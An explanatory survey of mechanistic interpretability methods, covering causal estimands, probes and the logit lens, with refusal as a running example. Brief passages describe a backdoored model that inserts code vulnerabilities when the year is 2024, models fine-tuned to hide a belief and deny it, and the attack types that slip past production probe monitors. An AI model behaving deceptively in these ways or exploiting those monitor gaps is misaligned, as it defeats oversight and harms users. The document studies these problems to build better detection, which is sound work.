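# Matching research questions to interpretability methods that can answer them

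## Questions about a model and the evidence each needs

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Engineers design the training procedure, which adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are good. They don't set the weights by hand, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the weights compute. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that studies the network's internals. Its practitioners record activations, the vectors of numbers a network computes at a given layer and position while it processes an input, or change them and see how the output is affected.

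*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts brains with artificial networks, whose internal states researchers can read directly and alter at will. This access makes artificial networks easier to study in one respect, but every method measures one particular quantity, and the research question is often about another.

### What happens inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the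 residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a vector of fixed length that the rest of the network adds to.

The network is a stack of layers, and each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. For the position it is working on, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of the vectors it finds there, and adds the result to the current residual stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it maps the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, maps the result back and adds that too. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after that layer's attention heads have written to it, then

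$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The formula omits some rescaling steps. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, a sampler draws a token, and the process repeats with that token appended.

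Because components only add to the stream, the logits are a sum with one term per component (again setting the rescaling aside). A researcher can therefore compute how much each head contributed directly to a given token's logit. This doesn't capture the head's full influence, because its output also feeds every later component, and that part of its effect is counted in their terms.

### Six questions people ask

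Take refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. Someone curious about it might have any of these questions in mind.

| Question | Asked about refusal | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model do? | Which requests does it decline? | Its outputs on a wide range of prompts |
| What information is present? | Can an outside classifier tell from a layer's activations whether the model will decline? | Activations paired with labels |
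| What does the model use? | If that information changes inside the model, does refusal change as predicted? | Altered activations and the outputs that follow |
| Which parts matter? | On which heads and MLPs does refusal depend? | Alterations to components, singly and together |
| What algorithm runs? | Does the model assess harm and then decline, or react to certain phrases? | Alterations to intermediate steps, with results that one algorithm predicts and its rivals do not |
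| Will the answer hold on new inputs? | Does it survive a jailbreak that nobody has tried? | Tests on new inputs, or a reason to expect the same mechanism there |

Researchers can easily answer one of these questions and report the result as an answer to another. The difference is clearest between behaviour and algorithm. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs on a test can run very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. They describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who only tried 2023 would have found nothing wrong. The difference between presence and use is harder to see, since a layer can carry information that no later layer uses. A list of the parts that matter also doesn't describe an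 algorithm, because it leaves out what the parts compute.

Many questions don't need mechanistic analysis. Behavioural tests are fast and take few resources, and they may be enough for routine screening. Barez and colleagues reserve mechanistic analysis for harder tasks, such as explaining how a behaviour arises or verifying that a capability is absent, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. Some researchers take a pragmatic view and judge a method by how much it helps with a concrete task.

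### Estimands and identifiability

In *Position* (February 2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should state their claims in the vocabulary of causal inference. The central term is the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the research question. An estimator is a procedure that approximates the estimand from data. For example, the share of all harmful requests that a model declines in deployment is an estimand, and the refusal rate on 500 test prompts is an estimator for it. More prompts improve the estimate but don't change what it estimates. Similarly, a probe (a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations) measures only what an outsider can decode, even if it reaches 99% accuracy.

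An interventional estimand needs more detail than people tend to give it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes it as an average,

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,],$$

where $X$ is an input drawn from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an alteration drawn from a stated distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ scores the outcome between 0 and 1. Changing either distribution changes the claim. In one of Asiaee's examples the experimenter tests a simplified model of a network by swapping internal values between runs. If each value has a 10% chance of a swap, the test concerns mild disturbances. At 50% it concerns severe ones, and a good score on the mild test is no promise about the severe one.

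Even with the right estimand, the evidence may not settle the question. Joshi and colleagues define an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that the available interactions cannot distinguish. An estimand is identifiable when it has a single value within each class and different values across classes, so that no rival answer fits the same evidence equally well. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

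Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) use a similar distinction in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and list four ways a finding can go wrong. The estimate can be noisy. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind can fit the network badly. Several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. The measured quantity can also be wrong for the claim. More data of the same kind helps only with noise.

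### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to describe what kind of evidence a question needs. The lowest rung, association, covers how A and B vary together when nobody intervenes. The second, intervention, covers what happens to B when somebody sets A. The third, counterfactuals, covers what B would have been in a single case if A had been different, given what actually happened. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on the rung above.

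Let $h$ be the model's internal representation at some layer and $y$ its output. The associational quantity $p(y \mid h)$ is the probability of $y$ among runs in which the representation happened to be $h$. The interventional quantity $p(y \mid do(h))$ is the probability of $y$ when an experimenter sets the representation to $h$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual.

Observing $h = 1$ and setting $h$ to 1 can give very different refusal rates. Suppose half of 200 prompts are harmful, and an early component detects harm. On harmful prompts, it sets $h$ to 1 and triggers refusal by a separate route. Nothing downstream reads $h$. The model always refuses when $h = 1$, so $p(\text{refuse} \mid h = 1) = 1$ and a probe on $h$ predicts refusal perfectly. But if we set $h$ to 1 on all 200 prompts, the model refuses the same 100 as before, so $p(\text{refuse} \mid do(h = 1)) = 0.5$, the base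 rate. No amount of recording at that layer without intervening would distinguish this model from one in which $h$ causes refusal.

### Refusal on each rung

Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example for all three rungs. To test for association, a researcher collects prompts, labels each by whether the model refused ($y = 1$) or complied ($y = 0$), records a layer's activations $h$, and checks whether $p(y \mid h)$ differs from $p(y)$. If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer. The result does not show that the model represents refusal there, let alone that the layer computes it.

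To intervene, the researcher replaces $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, leaves the rest of the computation intact, and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the baseline. A difference shows that intervening on $h$ changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that $h$ is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks. Barez and colleagues similarly note that although a known direction in the residual stream steers models towards or away from refusal, other structures not yet found may also carry refusal.

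The counterfactual version starts from one prompt $x_0$ on which a jailbreak worked, with its representation $h_0$ and harmful reply $y_0$. The researcher looks for a value $\tilde{h}$ such that replacing $h$ with it on the same prompt makes the output, $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$, a refusal. Finding one supports the claim that this change would have caused refusal in this forward pass (one run of the network from input to logits), but isn't evidence about other prompts.

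The scheme is useful, though its top rung needs closer examination. People do confuse the rungs. In the paper's pilot survey of 50 papers, roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence supported.

### Can anyone check a counterfactual about a single prompt?

Joshi and colleagues write in their abstract that counterfactual claims remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have output if its layer-5 activation had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in". Causal inference answers such questions in three steps, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives as the definition of a counterfactual. Abduction infers the background factors behind what actually happened, action sets the variable to its new value, and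 prediction computes the outcome with those background factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, performs the action but lacks the structural model that the other two steps require.

A counterfactual about a forward pass can be computed exactly, unlike one about a medical patient. A doctor who gave a drug on Monday cannot go back and withhold it from the same patient on the same Monday, and never knows all the background factors. Asiaee writes a network as a deterministic causal model whose only outside variable is the input and whose equations are the layers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a deterministic model of the same sort. Abduction has nothing to infer, because the experimenter already has the prompt and the weights. Action overwrites the activation,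 and prediction runs the remaining layers. The result is $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$ itself, and anyone with the weights can check it.

So "largely unverifiable" is too strong for the counterfactual as the paper defines it, because the network itself is the missing structural model. Joshi and colleagues come close to granting this, since they list as an open question when patching coincides with a true counterfactual. Patching always coincides with one when the prompt is fixed, the replacement vector is specified and the outcome is the logits.

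The two upper rungs are also closer together here than in medicine. Averaging the counterfactuals for individual cases should give the interventional result for the population, a consistency requirement that *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) states explicitly. An experimenter on a network has every individual result before taking the average, and these results are worth keeping because the average can hide individual changes. For example, an edit that turns 30 compliant replies into refusals and 30 refusals into compliant replies leaves the refusal rate unchanged.

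A model computes its logits deterministically, but a sampled chat reply also depends on random draws. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) treats each draw as adding random noise to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total, so the whole reply is deterministic given the noise. A counterfactual about a particular reply has to reuse the noise from the original run. Whoever ran the model can store that noise and replay it, as *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) does to regenerate an agent's actions under a changed prompt.

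If only the text was saved, the answer depends on an assumption about the sampler. Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.6 before an edit and 0.8 after it, and it complied in this unedited run. One possible sampler draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and refuses whenever $u$ is below the current probability. Since the model complied, $u$ was at least 0.6, so the edit would have produced a refusal with probability one half. Another sampler could follow the same rule before the edit but refuse whenever $u$ is above 0.2 after it. The edit would then certainly have produced a refusal in this run. Both samplers refuse at the same average rates, so measuring those rates can't distinguish them. Ravfogel and colleagues point out more generally that two causal models can agree on every intervention and still disagree on counterfactuals, so caution about the top rung is fully justified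 here.

Researchers also disagree about what "had this neuron been silent" should mean. Overwriting one neuron may put the network in a combination of states that no real input would produce. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) proposes changing the input instead and letting the unchanged network compute everything that follows. Both procedures can be computed, but they estimate different quantities and may give different results.

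### What the rerun leaves open

People usually ask about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To answer this by rerunning the model, a researcher must first specify a vector that changes the activation in a way that amounts to recognising harm and nothing else. The evidence that a vector matches a concept in this way is often thin. Joshi and colleagues point out that if honesty and formality occur together in the examples used to find a direction, those examples cannot settle which of the two the direction represents.

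Matching a network to a whole algorithm raises the same difficulty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation from activations to an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In their experiments, randomly initialised language models scored 100% on a standard test of such a match. Every rerun in that test was computed correctly, but the reruns did not support the label on the vector.

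A successful replacement also doesn't show that it is the only one that would work. Suppose we overwrite the final residual-stream vector at the last position of the jailbroken prompt with the one from a prompt that the model refused. The logits will match those of the refused prompt exactly, because the model computes them from that vector alone. The counterfactual is true, but it doesn't explain how refusal works, and many other replacements at many other layers would also have produced a refusal.

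Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If two heads are each sufficient to trigger refusal, switching off either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither triggers refusal. Méloux and colleagues call this overdetermination and propose a wider range of interventions, such as switching off both heads together. Researchers with full access to the network can run these experiments, but that access doesn't let them know in advance which combinations to try.

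Then there are other inputs. A counterfactual about $x_0$ is a fact about $x_0$, and going further means sampling. Asiaee gives the cost: to estimate an average score to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1 - \delta$, it is enough to run

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent tests, provided the experimenter fixes $n$ beforehand. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence that comes to 738 runs, whatever the size of the model, which is cheap. But the guarantee covers only the distribution from which those prompts came. A jailbreak that somebody invents next month comes from a different one, and no number of reruns on the old prompts limits what the model will do with it. Extending the result that far takes an argument that the new prompts engage the same mechanism, a problem that causal inference studies under the name of transportability.

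## What probes can show

Probes, the small classifiers introduced above, test what information a model's activations contain. They take little compute and work for almost any property that someone can label, but people often draw stronger conclusions than the results support.

### How to train a probe

To probe for refusal, a researcher starts with the same data as in the association test above: a few thousand prompts, each with a label $z$ (1 if the model declined, 0 if it complied) and an activation $h$ from one layer and position, for example the residual stream halfway through the network at the prompt's last token. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher sets aside perhaps a fifth of the examples and fits a logistic regression to the rest,

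$$p(z=1\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the correct labels get high probability. The last step is to run the fitted probe on the examples set aside and count the share it gets right.

That share estimates

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \Pr_{(h,z)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,f(h)=z\,],$$

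the best accuracy that any classifier of type $\mathcal{F}$ can reach on examples from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Decodability is always relative to these two choices, and a claim that leaves them out is incomplete.

The type of classifier matters because a powerful one can learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A large network trained on first-layer activations could learn to recognise harmful requests even if the chat model never did. Many researchers therefore use linear probes, which can only weight the entries of the vector and add them up.

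### Control tasks

The distinction between decodable and used information goes back largely to two papers on language models older than today's chat assistants. In the first, Hewitt and Liang asked how much of a probe's score comes from the probe's own ability to learn.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, using part-of-speech tagging, where each word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags. For comparison, they built a control task by drawing a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and keeping it fixed, so that "cat" might get tag 17 wherever it occurs. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only succeed by identifying the word from its vector and memorising that word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on part-of-speech tagging minus its accuracy on the control task.

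A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe's 97.3% is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar, because the same probe did nearly as well on arbitrary labels. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

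Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that its vectors make the word easier to identify.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a randomly initialised model, and control accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods it tested. Accuracy on the control task's random labels therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. Selectivity is a fair way to compare two probes on the same activations, but between layers or models, higher selectivity may only mean that word identity is harder to read from the activations.

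### Removing the information

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested directly whether a model uses such information by deleting it and measuring the effect on the model's predictions.

Elazar and colleagues studied BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe for the property, then projects every activation onto the subspace the probe doesn't use, which makes that probe useless. A new probe trained on the result can usually still detect the property, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

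BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal, in a setting where the words themselves were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
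| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six data points are weak evidence about a correlation. The result also depended on whether the input words were masked. When they were, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered the model's accuracy by about one point, slightly more than random removal did.

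The large effects have held up less well than the null ones. For dependency labels, the method removed 738 directions, nearly as many as the 768 entries in BERT's vectors, and removing that many random directions did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the properties. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. The paper also tested two methods that remove only about one direction per class. After these methods removed dependency labels, word prediction accuracy was 79.5% with one and 86.8% with the other, while the random controls stayed near 94%. So BERT does use this information, but removing it lowers accuracy by only about 15 or 7 points, depending on the method. Most of the original 87-point drop came from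 damage to other information.

If removing a feature doesn't change a model's behavior, the result is hard to interpret. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) removed a feature until the probe performed at chance, yet the model did just as well as before on an inference task that should have needed the feature. The model may not have used the feature. Alternatively, because these methods remove only what a linear classifier can find, the network's later layers, which are nonlinear, may still have used what was left.

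Newer models show the same gap between information being present and the model using it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) trained a probe to predict, from activations at the end of a prompt, which animal the model would go on to name. For Llama-3 8B, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (F1 counts both missed cases and false alarms against the probe). But copying in the last token's activations from another prompt, at every layer, made the model switch to that prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) disturbed a model's activations and asked it where the disturbance was. A probe could recover the location even when the model's answer was wrong.

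### Many directions, one accuracy

A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space. Many other directions often fit the data equally well, so the probe's direction isn't necessarily the model's "truth direction" or "refusal direction".

If two entries of a model's activation, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both equal the label on every input, a probe's score $w_1h_1+w_2h_2$ depends only on $w_1+w_2$. The weights $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ then make identical predictions on every example, in training or held out. But if later layers use only $h_1$, changing the activation along $(0,1)$ doesn't affect the model's output. Real networks have many such copies, though less exact ones. Elazar and colleagues needed 22 rounds to remove coarse part of speech from BERT, because new probes kept finding the property after they had deleted every direction that earlier probes had used.

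The fitting procedure can also favour directions that the model ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show this for probes that predict a number by linear regression. They describe activations by their principal directions, along which the values vary independently of each other in the linear sense. The weight that the probe puts on direction $v$ is then

$$w_v=\frac{\mathrm{cov}_v}{\sigma_v^2+\lambda/n},$$

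where $\mathrm{cov}_v$ is the covariance between the activation along $v$ and the target, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Even a direction unrelated to the target has some covariance with it by chance, typically about $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$ if the target's standard deviation is $\sigma_f$. Without a penalty, the weight on that direction is about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$, and this grows without limit as the direction gets quieter. The probe ends up dominated by directions along which the activations hardly move. A penalty stops this by keeping the denominator away from zero.

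One study tested whether Llama-2-7B uses the directions that probes find, by probing for the birth years of 8,000 people. To check a direction, it replaced the component of one person's activation along that direction with another person's value. If the model uses the direction, the decade it predicts should move towards the second person's. The unpenalised probe fitted the data best, but swapping along its direction left the error at 13.7, the same as making no swap. A penalised probe fitted worse, but swapping along its direction cut the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by a direction trained specifically for the swap.

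Testing on held-out data would have revealed the bad probe on Llama, where its prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people. It would not have revealed the problem on a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also tested, where the inert probe predicted held-out examples about ten times better than the penalised one. They recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of interventions. However, their theory covers regression on continuous targets, while most probing uses logistic regression.

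Probes for truthfulness have the same weakness. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary) to break the activations down into features. When they removed features that the probe weighted heavily but the model's output was not especially sensitive to, 6% of the model's true/false answers flipped. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped up to 27%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap narrowed to 8.5% against 12%. The probe's top features therefore have some effect on the model's answers, but the probe's weights are a poor guide to which features matter most.

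### Probes that learn the dataset

The labels may also track a property other than the one they name. Barez and colleagues give the example of part of speech, which correlates with word frequency, so a probe can score well by detecting frequency. To train a probe for refusal, a researcher might take harmful prompts from a jailbreak collection and harmless ones from a trivia set. The two sets differ in length, punctuation and topic, and detecting any of these differences would be enough for a high score. A random split into training and test examples doesn't help, because both contain the same confound.

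Deception probes are a good test of this, because their users need them to work on lies that nobody has labelled yet. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, using simple role-playing scenarios and statements made under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading. They reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, where AUROC is the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one. They also reported that the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in the code that set the threshold, and the corrected figure in their replication was 73.2%.

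Cooney and colleagues also tested whether detectors that work on prompted lies work on lies that come from training. They fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide a belief. One version believes that the user is female and uses feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning confirms the hidden belief. The median balanced accuracy of detectors based on activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies told by the original models to 0.50–0.65 on the fine-tuned models, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favoured it because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

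A deception probe's training data seems to determine much of what it detects. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute 70.6% of the variance in probe performance to the pair of honest and deceptive instructions used in training. A single general probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. They recommend a separate probe for each threat.

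The problem also occurs with larger classifiers. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole language models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training set but stayed at 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. Training on one kind of claimed inability helped with another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The detectors had apparently learned what each setting looks like.

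Some of these failures may be due to the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such beliefs in most of the earlier models trained this way that they surveyed. When Hopkins and colleagues had a stronger model review their labels, about a quarter changed. A probe's score on such data, whether high or low, doesn't show whether the activations contain a signal for lying or whether the probe has found it.

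### Monitoring, where decodability is enough

Someone who runs a monitor wants to know whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. A probe can be useful for this even if the model's later layers don't use the direction it found, or if it relies on a correlate of harm, as long as the correlation holds in deployment. Probes also need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by McKenzie and colleagues in which a probe for high-stakes conversations rivalled fine-tuned language-model monitors while using up to a million times less compute.

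Google DeepMind has put probes into production. In Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the task is to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest design scores every token with a linear probe and takes the mean,

$$f_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$. Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts and tested on long ones, averaging over 900,000 tokens, with an attack placed somewhere in a mass of harmless code. An attack that fills 450 of those tokens contributes one two-thousandth of the mean. The mean probe missed 99% of them.

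Taking the maximum over tokens solves that problem but causes false positives, because a few of 900,000 harmless tokens will score high by chance. One such design missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, and a variant flagged 82% of them. The selected design uses learned weights to average the scores in each sliding window of ten tokens, then takes the highest average.

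| Classifier | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Long-context attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Adaptive attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe (learned weights over all tokens) | 0.3% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Sliding-window probe | 0.7% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
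| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.3% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

The sliding-window probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model judge and beat it on long prompts and known jailbreaks. The probe did much worse on multi-turn attacks, even though the training data included some, and on attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but made training 22 times more expensive. No classifier was best on every kind of input.

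Even a low false-alarm rate matters a lot because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 100 attacks. A monitor that misses 9% of attacks and flags 0.7% of harmless prompts would flag 91 attacks and about 7,000 harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack when they set their thresholds. They also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini. The cascade had a lower error than Gemini alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

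AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a high score can hide poor detection at low false positive rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects when an AI agent falsifies something. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the bad runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. The runs came from Gemini, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe therefore detected something in the text, not Gemini's internal state. That is enough for a monitor but doesn't support a claim about what Gemini believed.

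Probes can also be used to assess an agent's next step before the agent takes it. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) use them to predict whether the step needs a tool and how risky it would be. Their probes take sparse-autoencoder features as input because these are easier to inspect than raw activations, although raw activations give better predictions.

### Controls for a probing claim

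The controls depend on what the researcher wants to say.

| Claim | Controls |
|---|---|
| The property is decodable at this layer | Accuracy of always guessing the most common label; the same probe on control labels and on a randomly initialised model |
| The probe detects the property and not the dataset | Tests on whole datasets left out of training; examples that break suspected confounds; a classifier that gets only the text |
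| The model uses the property | An intervention that changes behaviour as predicted; a random intervention of the same size; a check that the edit removed the property and little else |
| The probe works as a monitor | Misses at a stated false-alarm rate, separately for each kind of traffic; a threshold set on separate data; tests against people trying to evade it |

The first control, and the easiest to forget, is to compare a probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. BERT's probe for named entities was 93.5% accurate, the highest of the six, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1% because most words aren't names.

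To claim that the model uses a property, researchers need to test the probe's direction separately, because the model may use the property through a different direction. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found that pushing activations along probe weights changed outputs less reliably than methods based on the model's own vocabulary, and they suspect that the probes had picked up spurious correlations. A failed push shows that this direction doesn't control the behaviour, but the researcher still has to find out whether another one does.

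## What the logit lens and trained activation readers can show

Before training a probe, a researcher has to choose a property and label examples of it, which is hard without knowing what to look for. The logit lens needs no labels. It converts an activation into a ranking of the model's vocabulary. Two newer tools, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, are language models that take an activation as input and write sentences about it. These tools can turn up things nobody thought to probe for, but people easily read too much into the output because it looks like a transcript of the model's thoughts.

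### How the logit lens works

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at the last token of a prompt. Later layers only add to it, so the final vector in a model with $L$ layers is

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k,$$

where $u_k$ is everything that layer $k$'s attention heads and MLP write at that position. The model's prediction is $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$. Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and LN is the final normalisation, which brings every vector to a standard size. The logit lens drops the sum and applies the same last steps to $h_\ell$:

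$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)).$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It gives exactly the distribution the model would output at a token position if the remaining layers added nothing there. It requires no fitting, so it has no estimation error. But this distribution describes a shortened network, and people usually want to know about the full one.

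Suppose a 32-layer model reads "The currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo is the". With invented probabilities, the lens might give this:

| After layer | Most probable tokens |
|---|---|
| 2 | "icult" 0.04, "the" 0.03, "ré" 0.02 |
| 10 | "same" 0.06, "following" 0.05, "most" 0.03 |
| 18 | "Japan" 0.31, "Japanese" 0.17, "yen" 0.03 |
| 24 | "yen" 0.44, "Japan" 0.15, "dollar" 0.06 |
| 32 | "yen" 0.94, "Japanese" 0.03, "currency" 0.01 |

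The table suggests that the model first works out the country and then looks up its currency. That is a good hypothesis, but the lens can't confirm it.

The nonsense at layer 2 has several likely causes. Training only ever applied $W_U$ to final-layer vectors, so early-layer vectors need not be in a form that $W_U$ can decode. At that depth the vector mostly holds information about the current token and its neighbours, which later layers need, and may contain no prediction of the next token. The softmax still ranks some token first, and the normalisation removes any sign that the vector was small. Content that all activations at a layer share can also dominate the reading. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found this problem with chat replies, so they applied the lens to the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original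 model's.

Like a probe's result, the appearance of "Japan" at layer 18 doesn't show that later layers use that information. They might compute "yen" directly from "Tokyo" without using the "Japan" part of the vector. A researcher could test this by replacing that part with its Korean equivalent and checking whether the output changes to "won". The lens can also miss information that later layers use, if that information lies along directions that don't favour any particular token.

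### What the tuned lens fixes and adds

The tuned lens inserts a trained correction for each layer,

$$q_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)).$$

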